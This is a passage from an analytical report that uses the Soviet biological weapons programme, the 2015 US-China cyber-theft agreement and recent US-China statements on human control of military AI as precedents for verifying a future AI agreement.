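A second defector, Biopreparat's deputy director Ken Alibek, left in 1992 and supplied much of the detail, including many of the staff numbers. Not all of it is reliable. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes plans to arm long-range missiles with anthrax, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had such a warhead. The Los Angeles Times (2007) quoted a complaint that Alibek sometimes passed on hearsay as fact. But Pasechnik's testimony, Yeltsin's admission and Western visits to the plants establish the main facts without Alibek's account.

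### Did the treaty encourage the programme?

Some people think the treaty made things worse. One argument is that Moscow believed Washington was cheating. The KGB did tell Soviet weapons scientists this, and the Soviet health minister complained that his 1972 tour of a former American germ laboratory was superficial.

Washington had even encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army used double agents to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. Some messages sent after Nixon's announcement suggested that a secret germ weapons programme was continuing. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 book and thought it might have reinforced what Moscow already believed, according to the Federation of American Scientists'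 *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. But Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the deception had not affected the decision to cheat. The Communist Party papers Leitenberg obtained never mention it, but this is weak evidence because they begin in 1986, fifteen years after that decision. Alibek came to think that the most senior Soviet officials must have known the Americans had stopped, because Soviet spies had found no real evidence of a continuing programme.

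The other version is that Moscow saw an advantage in American disarmament. A review of Alibek's memoir in the New York Review of Books describes the treaty as a chance for a Soviet monopoly and says Ovchinnikov persuaded the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to use it as cover for a secret weapons programme. Secrecy makes military sense, because a country that does not expect an attack will not stock the right vaccines. Davis (1999) argues in *Nuclear Blindness* that Western governments did stop paying attention once the treaty existed. But Alibek joined the programme in 1975 and did not witness the original decision. Zilinskas also thinks secrecy was part of the appeal, but infers this from Soviet military thinking. The Soviet documents from the time of the decision remain classified, so neither version rests on a record of what the leaders said.

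There is better evidence for a more ordinary explanation, that biologists promoted weapons to get funding for their field. The Soviet state had suppressed genetics until 1964, and biologists needed a great deal of money to catch up with the West. Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed said Ovchinnikov won over the leadership. He supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, and none of the interviewees was present when the leaders decided.

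The dates also suggest that the treaty was not the main cause of the expansion. Moscow agreed in March 1971 to negotiate a separate ban on biological weapons, and the Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of that year, some months before anyone signed the treaty. The leaders knew what they were about to promise, so they may have taken the American withdrawal into account. But the programme was already more than forty years old, and Ovchinnikov's argument would have worked without a treaty. The treaty probably had more effect on the programme's form, since the work now had to be secret and much of it needed a civilian disguise.

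The Soviet motive matters for designing a better rule. If Soviet leaders acted out of fear, they were in a trust dilemma, and wider access to American laboratories might have reassured them. If they wanted a monopoly on biological weapons, they were in a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, proof that the Americans had disarmed would only have made cheating more attractive, and the ban lacked a serious risk of getting caught.

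### Why the inspection protocol collapsed

From 1995 the treaty's members negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. By early 2001 the draft required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. An international body would visit some of these sites routinely and could investigate others on suspicion. In July the United States rejected the draft and said rewriting could not fix it. In December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the group never met again.

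American officials objected that the inspections were too weak to catch a determined cheat, yet would expose commercial and defence secrets. Both can be true, because inspectors who give notice before visiting a declared factory may learn how it makes its products but will not find an undeclared weapons plant somewhere else.

A drug company's most valuable secret may be the microbe it uses or how it grows that microbe, and an inspector's swab of a fermenter could reveal the microbe. In 1994 Russian officials toured the American drug maker Pfizer's plants under the 1992 agreement, while Russia's own military laboratories stayed closed to visits. The industry's trade association then lobbied against routine visits.

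The defence secrets were more awkward, because defenders study what an attacker might do, and that work can look just like a weapons programme. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials called this work defensive, but some arms control experts thought the bomblet violated the treaty. Inspections could have forced the US government to explain such projects, but might also have shown an enemy which attacks the United States was least ready for. This is the same trade-off between transparency and security, with the added difficulty that the secret work might itself have broken the treaty.

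The protocol might have failed even if the United States had supported it. Iran, China and other countries wanted it to loosen export controls on biological equipment, but Western governments refused. Members also disagreed about how intrusive the visits should be.

Supporters of inspections can point to Iraq, where UN inspectors in the 1990s found enough evidence to make the government admit it had produced biological weapons. Smithson considers this proof that such inspections can work. They can, but Iraq had just lost a war and was in a poor position to refuse them, whereas Russia was able to refuse inspections and did so.

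### The restraint that held

The Soviet case is the best-known violation of the treaty, but it is not typical. The United States destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities, and nobody has found evidence that it started again. The treaty now has 189 members, and most of them have never had a biological weapons programme. South Africa ran one in the 1980s while it was a member. The US government says that Russia and North Korea have programmes today and that China has never accounted for an earlier one. China denies ever having had one.

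Cross and Carus (2025) argue that states have rarely used biological weapons because the weapons have had limited military value and carry an unusually strong stigma. It is hard to tell how much each reason contributes. Germs take days to work and may infect the attacker's own troops, so most countries gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Still, the Soviet government lied about its programme for two decades, even to some of its own diplomats, which it probably would not have done if the stigma had not mattered to it.

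### Rules that scientists made

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves faster than governments could. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. In February 1975 about 150 people, including some from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk, and to put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US government turned these principles into rules for the research it funded. Scientists had good reasons to comply, since they would be the first to catch anything that escaped, and they depended on grants and publication. But these restraints did not reach secret laboratories, and in 1975 a Soviet government council approved a plan to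 engineer deadlier germs.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment almost at once, and the authorities stopped He's research. Official guidelines had ruled out such a pregnancy since 2003, but they carried no serious penalty. A court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime. Beijing can evidently enforce an international research norm when it wants to. But this was an easy case, because the experiment embarrassed the government and offered no military advantage, and He had publicized it himself.

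### What a promise without inspection is worth

The United States and most smaller countries gained more from obeying the biological weapons ban than from breaking it, because they had little use for the weapons and were safer if others had none. Soviet leaders evidently judged that cheating was to their advantage. They got the weapons cheaply and also got credit for signing the treaty.

Neither superpower could see what the other was doing. Western governments got a good picture of the Soviet programme only with the help of a defector, more than 14 years after the treaty entered into force. The United States had changed its behaviour before the treaty existed. Of the two, only the Soviet Union then sped up its work, and it became more secretive, moving the work into plants that could pass as civilian. The treaty's effect on other countries is harder to measure, but it probably kept some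 of them from starting programmes.

In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information every year about their relevant laboratories, but the Soviet declarations left out the weapons programme. According to Leitenberg, the Politburo discussed a proposal in November 1986 to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme. An AI agreement that relied on declarations would have the same weakness, because the computers that train a model for drug research can also train one for designing pathogens. As in the Soviet proposal, a developer could delete a forbidden model and keep the data and code needed to rebuild it.

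Declarations are still useful where neither side gains by lying, such as about accidents that could happen to both. They also give insiders a specific claim to contradict. Soviet scientists who objected to their work had nobody to tell, and leaving the country was almost impossible. An AI agreement would be stronger if it protected employees who reported false declarations, though this would help less in China, where an employee who told foreigners about a secret state project could expect prison. Both governments would also have to stop their intelligence services from hinting at secret AI projects to frighten the other side, as the FBI and the US Army did with biological weapons.

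## The 2015 US-China agreement on commercial cyber theft

In September 2015 the United States and China made a promise about hacking that, like the Biological Weapons Convention, banned activity according to its purpose and provided for no inspectors. It is the closest precedent for an AI agreement between them because it concerned a digital technology that both governments were already using against each other. Chinese break-ins at American companies fell sharply around that time, but how much the promise contributed to the decline is disputed.

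### What the two presidents promised

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced the agreement during Xi's state visit to Washington. It takes up a few lines of a White House fact sheet, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), which also covers ivory and tourism. Both governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

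The wording leaves a lot out. A government may still steal the design of a jet for its air force, though not to help a manufacturer sell jets. The agreement does not cover an employee who walks out with documents, because it applies only to theft through computer networks. A government can also say it did not know what its hackers were doing. At the leaders' press conference, Obama said Xi had told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, according to the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015).

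The agreement still allowed ordinary espionage because Washington wanted its own intelligence agencies to be able to continue it, as The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* (2018) explains. In the summer of 2015, the US government had revealed that hackers linked by officials to China had taken the personal records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said the United States would have done the same given the chance.

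The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, meet about it twice a year and set up a hotline for disputes over those requests. The agreement included no inspections or penalties.

### The pressure before the summit

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published evidence that a Chinese army unit had spent years stealing data from companies. Washington could have used this to embarrass Beijing, but a few months later Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of American hacking.

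In May 2014 the United States charged five officers from the same unit, its first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists five companies and a labour union as victims. One officer allegedly stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while the company was building four nuclear plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state company. Another allegedly took SolarWorld's costs, production data and legal advice during a trade dispute over cheap Chinese solar products. The unit also assigned an officer to build a "secret" database about the steel industry for a Chinese state company. China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in protest at the charges, and none of the five has stood trial.

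Obama signed an order in April 2015 that allowed the government to freeze the property of foreign hackers. By the end of August officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. On September 16 Obama called commercial cyber theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. By then Xi had sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington. After all-night talks, the administration put the sanctions on hold but did not rule them out, Fortune (2015) reported. Obama threatened sanctions again on the day of the agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama, China's Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying* (2015). The Council on Foreign Relations judged that the threat "seemed to have worked".

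### Counting the break-ins

The main public evidence on compliance is *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye. FireEye studied 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. Its data came from victims who had hired it to investigate and from customers whose networks it monitored. From early 2013 to mid-2016 it found 262 break-ins, 182 of them on American networks. More than 70 took place in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

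The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Another drop came shortly before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity.

The monthly figures must include break-ins that were still in progress, because 70 new ones a month would have added up to more than 262 in less than four months. A monthly total can therefore fall because victims find and remove intruders, even if hackers start just as many attacks. The figures for the most recent months are also too low. By Mandiant's count, a typical break-in discovered in 2015 had gone unnoticed for about five months, so a study published in June 2016 would have missed many that were under way in May. This delay cannot explain the first year of the decline, though.

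The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* quotes a critic who thought the sample was too small to show any trend. Still, FireEye had no obvious reason to invent one, since it lost business as Chinese hacking declined. It cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, according to International Business Times UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

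A bigger problem is that the study counted break-ins rather than what the hackers took. Many companies pay a managed service provider to run their computers, and a hacker who gets into one provider may reach dozens of its clients. According to a 2018 US indictment, a Chinese group had been doing this since at least 2014, including the whole time the count was falling.

### Why the number fell

The first drop came before the agreement, so the agreement can't have caused it, though it may have helped keep the number low. The 2014 indictment fits the dates much better. It did little to the five officers beyond limiting their foreign travel, but it showed Beijing that Washington could identify individual hackers and was willing to name them. FireEye thought Beijing had probably taken the American measures more seriously than sceptics in the United States had.

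Xi's reforms are another possible cause of the decline in break-ins. In February 2014 Xi took charge of a new central body for internet security, and he was already cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Army hackers who stole for companies on the side would have been an obvious target. China did not formally reorganize the army's hackers until December 31, 2015, too late to have started the decline, but preparations may have disrupted their work earlier. The reforms would also help explain why break-ins fell in 25 countries besides the United States, since American threats gave China less reason to spare companies in Italy or Brazil.

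The hackers may also have become harder to detect, though the company's case histories are mixed on this. One group used the same tools for two years to break into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States. Another replaced many of its tools after someone published a description of one of them. A third apparently stopped attacking American organizations and broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. Gadgets 360's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016) quotes a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky who saw a similar shift by a group called Mirage, which had apparently moved from the American energy industry to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics.

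FireEye saw no sign that the groups had all changed their methods together, as they might have if Beijing had ordered them to hide better. But a well-hidden break-in would not appear in its data. American pressure and Xi's reforms probably started the decline, and the agreement probably prolonged it. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much each contributed.

### The American accusations

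At first the agreement seemed to work. In June 2016 American security executives and government advisers said that China appeared to be keeping its word, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). Adam Segal, in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, found that the dispute had become much less tense. China made similar promises to Britain, Germany, Australia and the G20, and it reaffirmed its promise to the United States in October 2017, when Donald Trump was president.

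In March 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of violating the agreement, in a report that helped justify new tariffs. The rest of the government was slower to reach that conclusion. Mitchell (2018) reported in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* that in July the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" China's behaviour.

That December the United States charged two members of APT10, the group that had attacked managed service providers. The U.S. Department of Justice said they had worked with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The victims, in at least a dozen countries, included banks, carmakers, mining companies and biotechnology firms. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said that the hacking broke the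 2015 promise and that many of the targets were in industries that Chinese policy had singled out for growth. Britain said China had also broken its promises to Britain and the G20, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

Rosenstein added that more than 90% of the department's economic espionage cases over the past seven years involved China. But that figure depends on which cases prosecutors choose to bring, and it does not show whether theft rose or fell after 2015.

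Independent experts disagreed about whether China had kept its commitments. Segal reported that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute concluded in 2018 that China had clearly or probably broken them with the United States, Australia and Germany. Earlier that year, CNAS (2018) had found fairly little evidence of break-ins since 2015 that obviously violated the agreement. The later APT10 charges strengthen the American case but don't settle the question of intent, because proof that someone stole a file does not show what they meant to do with it. FireEye had faced this problem with hackers who collected files from an American technology company about navigation software, which is useful to both airlines and missile designers.

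The Chinese government has always denied stealing trade secrets, and it called the 2018 charges fabricated. Because it had never admitted to such theft, it gave up little by promising in 2015 not to commit it, a point that The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* attributes to sceptics.

### Water systems and telephone networks

In the 2020s, Washington worried most about intrusions that it believed were meant to enable sabotage, not to steal trade secrets. In 2023 Microsoft and the US government revealed that a Chinese group Microsoft called Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American infrastructure operators. American agencies said in February 2024 that the group's victims included communications, energy, transport and water organizations, and that it had been inside some of their networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt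 these services in a crisis or war.

The 2015 agreement did not cover hackers who break into critical infrastructure and wait. The fact sheet did welcome a United Nations report that said states should not intentionally damage such infrastructure, but these hackers have not damaged anything yet.

The White House said in December 2024 that another group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies. The group collected call records and listened to some politicians' calls. This was traditional spying, which the 2015 agreement left both governments free to do.

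Beijing denies responsibility for both groups and makes accusations of its own. A Chinese government centre said in 2024 that American agencies had invented Volt Typhoon. In 2025 police in Harbin named three people they accused of hacking the Asian Winter Games for the US National Security Agency, and the Ministry of State Security accused the same agency of breaking into China's national time service.

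The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had been less categorical in private. At a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, American participants understood them to link the infrastructure attacks to American support for Taiwan. If that interpretation is right, Volt Typhoon is part of a security dilemma over Taiwan, and a promise about trade secrets could not have prevented it.

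### A promise that depended on a threat

The United States said it already did not steal secrets for its companies, so the 2015 agreement required only China to change. In return, China mainly gained a successful summit and avoided sanctions. Whether China would keep benefiting from restraint depended on how Washington would respond if China cheated.

Suppose China expects to be punished with probability p if it steals secrets and q if it does not, and that the punishment would cause it a loss of L. Restraint then reduces its expected loss by (p − q)L, and China has a reason to hold back only if that reduction is greater than the value of the secrets. If p is 0.6, the reduction is half of L when q is 0.1 but only a tenth of L when q rises to 0.5.

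Something like this probably happened in 2018. The tariffs were a response to many complaints about Chinese trade and technology policy, so China could not have escaped them just by ending its hacking. Washington also held off on sanctions when it charged the APT10 hackers, according to ETCentric's *U.S. Charges Members of China's Elite APT10 with Hacking*. The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* argues that the agreement only modified China's behaviour and that a plausible threat of penalties was needed to get China to address the issue again. The record mostly supports this, but the attacks on service providers continued even in 2015, when the threat was strongest. The norm worked partially for a few years and was weakest against hackers who were hard to catch.

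Neither government could inspect the other, but private security companies did some of the monitoring. Lawfare argues that by documenting the decline in theft, they encouraged China to continue it. Officials could also cite a company's findings without revealing their own intelligence. The companies were much better at detecting a theft than at proving who had ordered it. AI makes proving responsibility harder because anyone can download a Chinese model, so an attack that uses one, like the one US officials alleged in 2026, may not involve the Chinese government.

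Judging theft by its purpose would work poorly for AI models too, because a stolen model could help both a Chinese company and the Chinese army. It would be easier to tell whether a country had kept a promise not to steal model weights for any reason, but that promise would also bind American intelligence agencies, which presumably want to know what Chinese laboratories have built.

For at least two years, many American companies probably faced fewer break-ins than they would have otherwise. Meanwhile, much of the hacking that Washington complained about moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) described China's operations by 2022 as "more stealthy, agile, and dangerous." The commission noted that Chinese researchers must now report software flaws to their government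 before making them public, which could give its hackers time to exploit them.

Theft by employees also continued, and ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) treats it as part of the same Chinese campaign as the hacking. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. Ding did not need to break in because he already had access to the files.

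The regular meetings had some value apart from any effect on theft. China-US Focus' *The China-US Cyber Spying Deal* (2016) credits the agreement with making cyber issues less political, so that officials could discuss them more easily. Officials met three times under Obama and once under Trump, in October 2017. The meetings then lapsed, a few months before the American accusations began.

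## Human control over military AI

Human control is the requirement that people, not AI systems, make specified military decisions. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed on a sentence endorsing a version of this requirement for nuclear weapons. According to a member of President Trump's cabinet, the two countries' presidents extended the idea to major military action in general in November 2026. As with the 2015 promise about hacking, nobody inspects either side's compliance, but it is less clear what would count as breaking these promises than it was for the hacking one.

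### The summits

The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first international summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a short "call to action" stating that people remain responsible for military decisions involving AI. It did not specify which decisions people had to make themselves.

At the same summit, the United States proposed its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the declaration, which is not legally binding, governments should train the people who use military AI, test systems throughout their working lives, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also included a provision for human control of every action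 critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the United States left this out of the final version of November 2023. By the end of 2024, more than 50 countries had endorsed the declaration, but China had not.

At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a "blueprint for action" that restored the nuclear clause, but China declined to endorse it. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed a list of principles, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because none wanted to restrict itself while its adversaries carried on.

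| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Proposed and endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
| A Coruña principles, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

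China stopped signing when the summit texts became more specific. The United States refused to sign after a change of president, and the Trump administration has opposed most international rules on AI, not only those on military use.

### One sentence about nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not done so before.

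The Lima wording covers only the decision itself, not the steps leading up to it. In its 2022 policy, the United States had promised to keep a person involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. Under the Lima wording, an AI system could detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, as long as a person then approved it.

A 1983 incident shows why the earlier steps matter. A Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov was useful because he had independent grounds for doubting the machine. An officer who sees only the machine's conclusion and a confidence score has much less basis for questioning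 it.

Rendall and colleagues raise this problem of over-reliance and add that an adversary might manipulate the AI. They accept that AI could make more rational decisions, but point out that a system short of superintelligence may miss things people grasp intuitively. They also doubt that every nuclear power would keep a promise of human control, since automation might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. They cite the precedent of the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, the version the Soviet Union built still relied on a few officers in a bunker to send the launch order, so it might have satisfied the Lima sentence.

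### What the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding on military AI to CNBC, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent gave three versions of it. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In another, SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". In the third, no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

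The first of these rules would apply to a single drone choosing a single truck, but the third might apply only to the order that starts a campaign, after which the drones could choose their own trucks.

The official Chinese account does not settle which is right. According to the state news agency's report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), by Yang and Wang (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report does not mention military use, and it presents the point as Xi's view rather than something the two men agreed. Xi had said much the same about human control in Washington two months earlier, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*.

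Trump's account was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches to AI, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

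This does not show that Bessent made the agreement up. Official summaries omit a lot, and Xi may well have agreed in conversation to something that Chinese officials did not want to publish before their military had studied it. Yang and Wang name four Chinese officials as present, including the foreign minister and the vice-premier for the economy, but no military officers. After Lima, both governments published the same commitment, so each could later quote it to the other. Washington has no such published commitment from Shenzhen to quote. That could change, because the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

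### Where a person can stand in a decision to use force

"Involved" could describe people at several points in an attack. Suppose a navy wants to use 200 drones against an enemy fleet.

Long before the battle, officials decide what kinds of target the drones may attack, and engineers train the software to recognise them. A commander later decides to attack, and sets the area and hours in which the drones may operate. Sensors and software then pick out particular ships. The drones might wait for someone to approve each strike, which specialists call having a human "in the loop", or they might attack unless someone stops them, which is called having a human "on the loop". If the drones have no radio link, nobody can approve or stop a strike, and the last human decision is the order to launch.

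A government could truthfully say that people were involved in all these cases, because even a drone that nobody can call back has a commander who sent it.

The value of requiring approval for each strike depends on how much time people have to review it. If the 200 drones each propose a target and one officer has half an hour to review them all, the officer has nine seconds for each. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each target recommended by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said analysts checked every target independently. If the magazine's sources were right, the officers' approval of each strike was a very weak check on the system.

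People can also fail when they have only one target to consider. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew decided whether to fire, but they trusted the computer and had little time to check it. They fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

Armies like supervision because one operator can watch many weapons, but the operator has to notice a mistake before the weapon acts on it. This may work for a slow vehicle in an empty desert, but it is much less promising for missile defence, where a few seconds matter. Navies have for decades let ship-defence guns fire automatically once a person has switched them to that mode. Few people object, because the guns shoot at incoming missiles and the crew can turn them off. Requiring approval for each shot would delay the guns' response and get sailors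 killed.

The word "major" is as much of a problem, because it could refer to the number of weapons, the expected deaths, the importance of the target or the risk of escalation. Sinking a coastguard vessel near Taiwan with a single drone would be a minor operation by number of weapons but a major one by risk of escalation. It is also unclear whether a cyberattack on a power grid counts as a military action.

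### American and Chinese policies on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not prohibit such weapons, though many people believe it does. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which depend on the weapon and the situation.

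In practice the directive mainly requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. They check, for example, that the weapon has passed realistic tests and will stop or prompt its operator for instructions if it cannot finish its task within the time and area the commander intended. Some weapons are exempt, including those that defend a ship or a base under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if the military need is urgent.

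China has published no comparable procedure. Instead, in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, it defined an unacceptable weapon by five features: it is lethal; no human intervenes at any point during its task; nobody can stop it once it has started; it kills indiscriminately; and it learns from its surroundings until its behaviour goes beyond what people expected. China has said it would support a ban on using such weapons, but not on developing them.

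A weapon meets the definition only if it has all five features. Few generals would want such a weapon, since it might attack their own troops. The definition therefore sounds strict but leaves China free to build nearly anything it wants. The US directive covers far more weapons but only requires officials to review them.

| Weapon | How a person is involved | American directive (2023) | Chinese definition |
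|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes targets and waits | Approves each strike | No special senior review | Acceptable |
| Attacks targets it selects, but an operator can stop it | Supervises | Senior review, with exceptions for some defences | Acceptable |
| Attacks targets it selects in a set area, and nobody can stop it | Orders the launch | Senior review | Acceptable unless it also has the other features |

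Each government could keep its present policy and still declare that it honours the Shenzhen understanding. To make the wording restrict something, a negotiator would have to get both sides to rule out a row in a table like this one.

### What outsiders could observe

Human control is even harder to verify than the warheads on a missile. Changing a software setting can allow a drone that previously needed human approval to attack on its own, and satellite images would not show the change. Inspecting the code would show only what the drone was running that day, and would also teach the inspector how to defeat it. This is a severe form of the transparency-security trade-off.

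Foreign analysts can still watch how armed forces prepare, including how many operators a drone unit trains. A unit with two operators for 500 drones can't be planning to approve each strike. Analysts can learn more from exercises, because remotely controlled weapons depend on radio traffic, which other countries can often detect even when they cannot decode it. If drones keep finding and hitting moving targets after the exercise's organisers jam their radios, they are almost certainly choosing targets on their own.

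Military doctrine, particularly on nuclear weapons, also gives some indication of how much control humans will keep. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards a posture in which it could launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the first warhead lands. The United States has long had this option. It gives leaders only minutes to decide, which creates pressure to let software do more of the assessment. Steps by either country to give its leaders more time would be better evidence of human control than another diplomatic statement.

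This evidence can show what a military is able to do and what it practises, but not what a commander will permit once a war is under way. Published doctrine may also differ from secret orders. The Soviet Union, for example, publicly renounced biological weapons while secretly developing them.

### What the two militaries are building

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, explicitly to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. It reportedly delivered hundreds by the deadline. The effort has since grown. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (DefenseScoop, December 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans a new command to bring its drone programmes together. The memo, dated November 30, eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting, sets a target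 of October 1, 2027 for the command to begin operating.

"Intelligentised" warfare, in which AI plays a central part, has been an official goal of China's armed forces since at least 2019. They displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a test in which one soldier supervised a swarm of more than 200 drones, though one person could hardly judge 200 attacks.

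None of these programmes necessarily breaks the Shenzhen understanding, which is a good reason to doubt that it limits much. The US and Chinese militaries both want weapons that keep working when the enemy jams their communications. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used drones whose operator picks a target and whose software steers the last stretch after the radio link fails. A rule that requires approval for each strike would stop about a tenth of an army's attacks if jamming blocked one message in ten, and nearly all of them if it blocked nine in ten. The United States and China would both expect heavy jamming in a war over Taiwan.

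Wider negotiations are moving slowly. On November 21, 2026, two days after Shenzhen, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reported that experts have two years to draw up a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus. Neither the United States nor China blocked this decision, but either could block the text in 2028.

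The drafters will face the question avoided in Shenzhen. Many governments favour prohibiting weapons that people cannot control and regulating other autonomous weapons. China can support that prohibition without giving anything up if its own definition of the prohibited weapons prevails. The United States voted for the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but against a similar one in 2025.

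### Cheap talk, or help in a crisis?

Economists call a promise cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can enforce it. The Lima and Shenzhen statements both fit that definition. A government would make the same statements whether or not it planned to automate its weapons, so the statements alone should not change anyone's mind about its plans.

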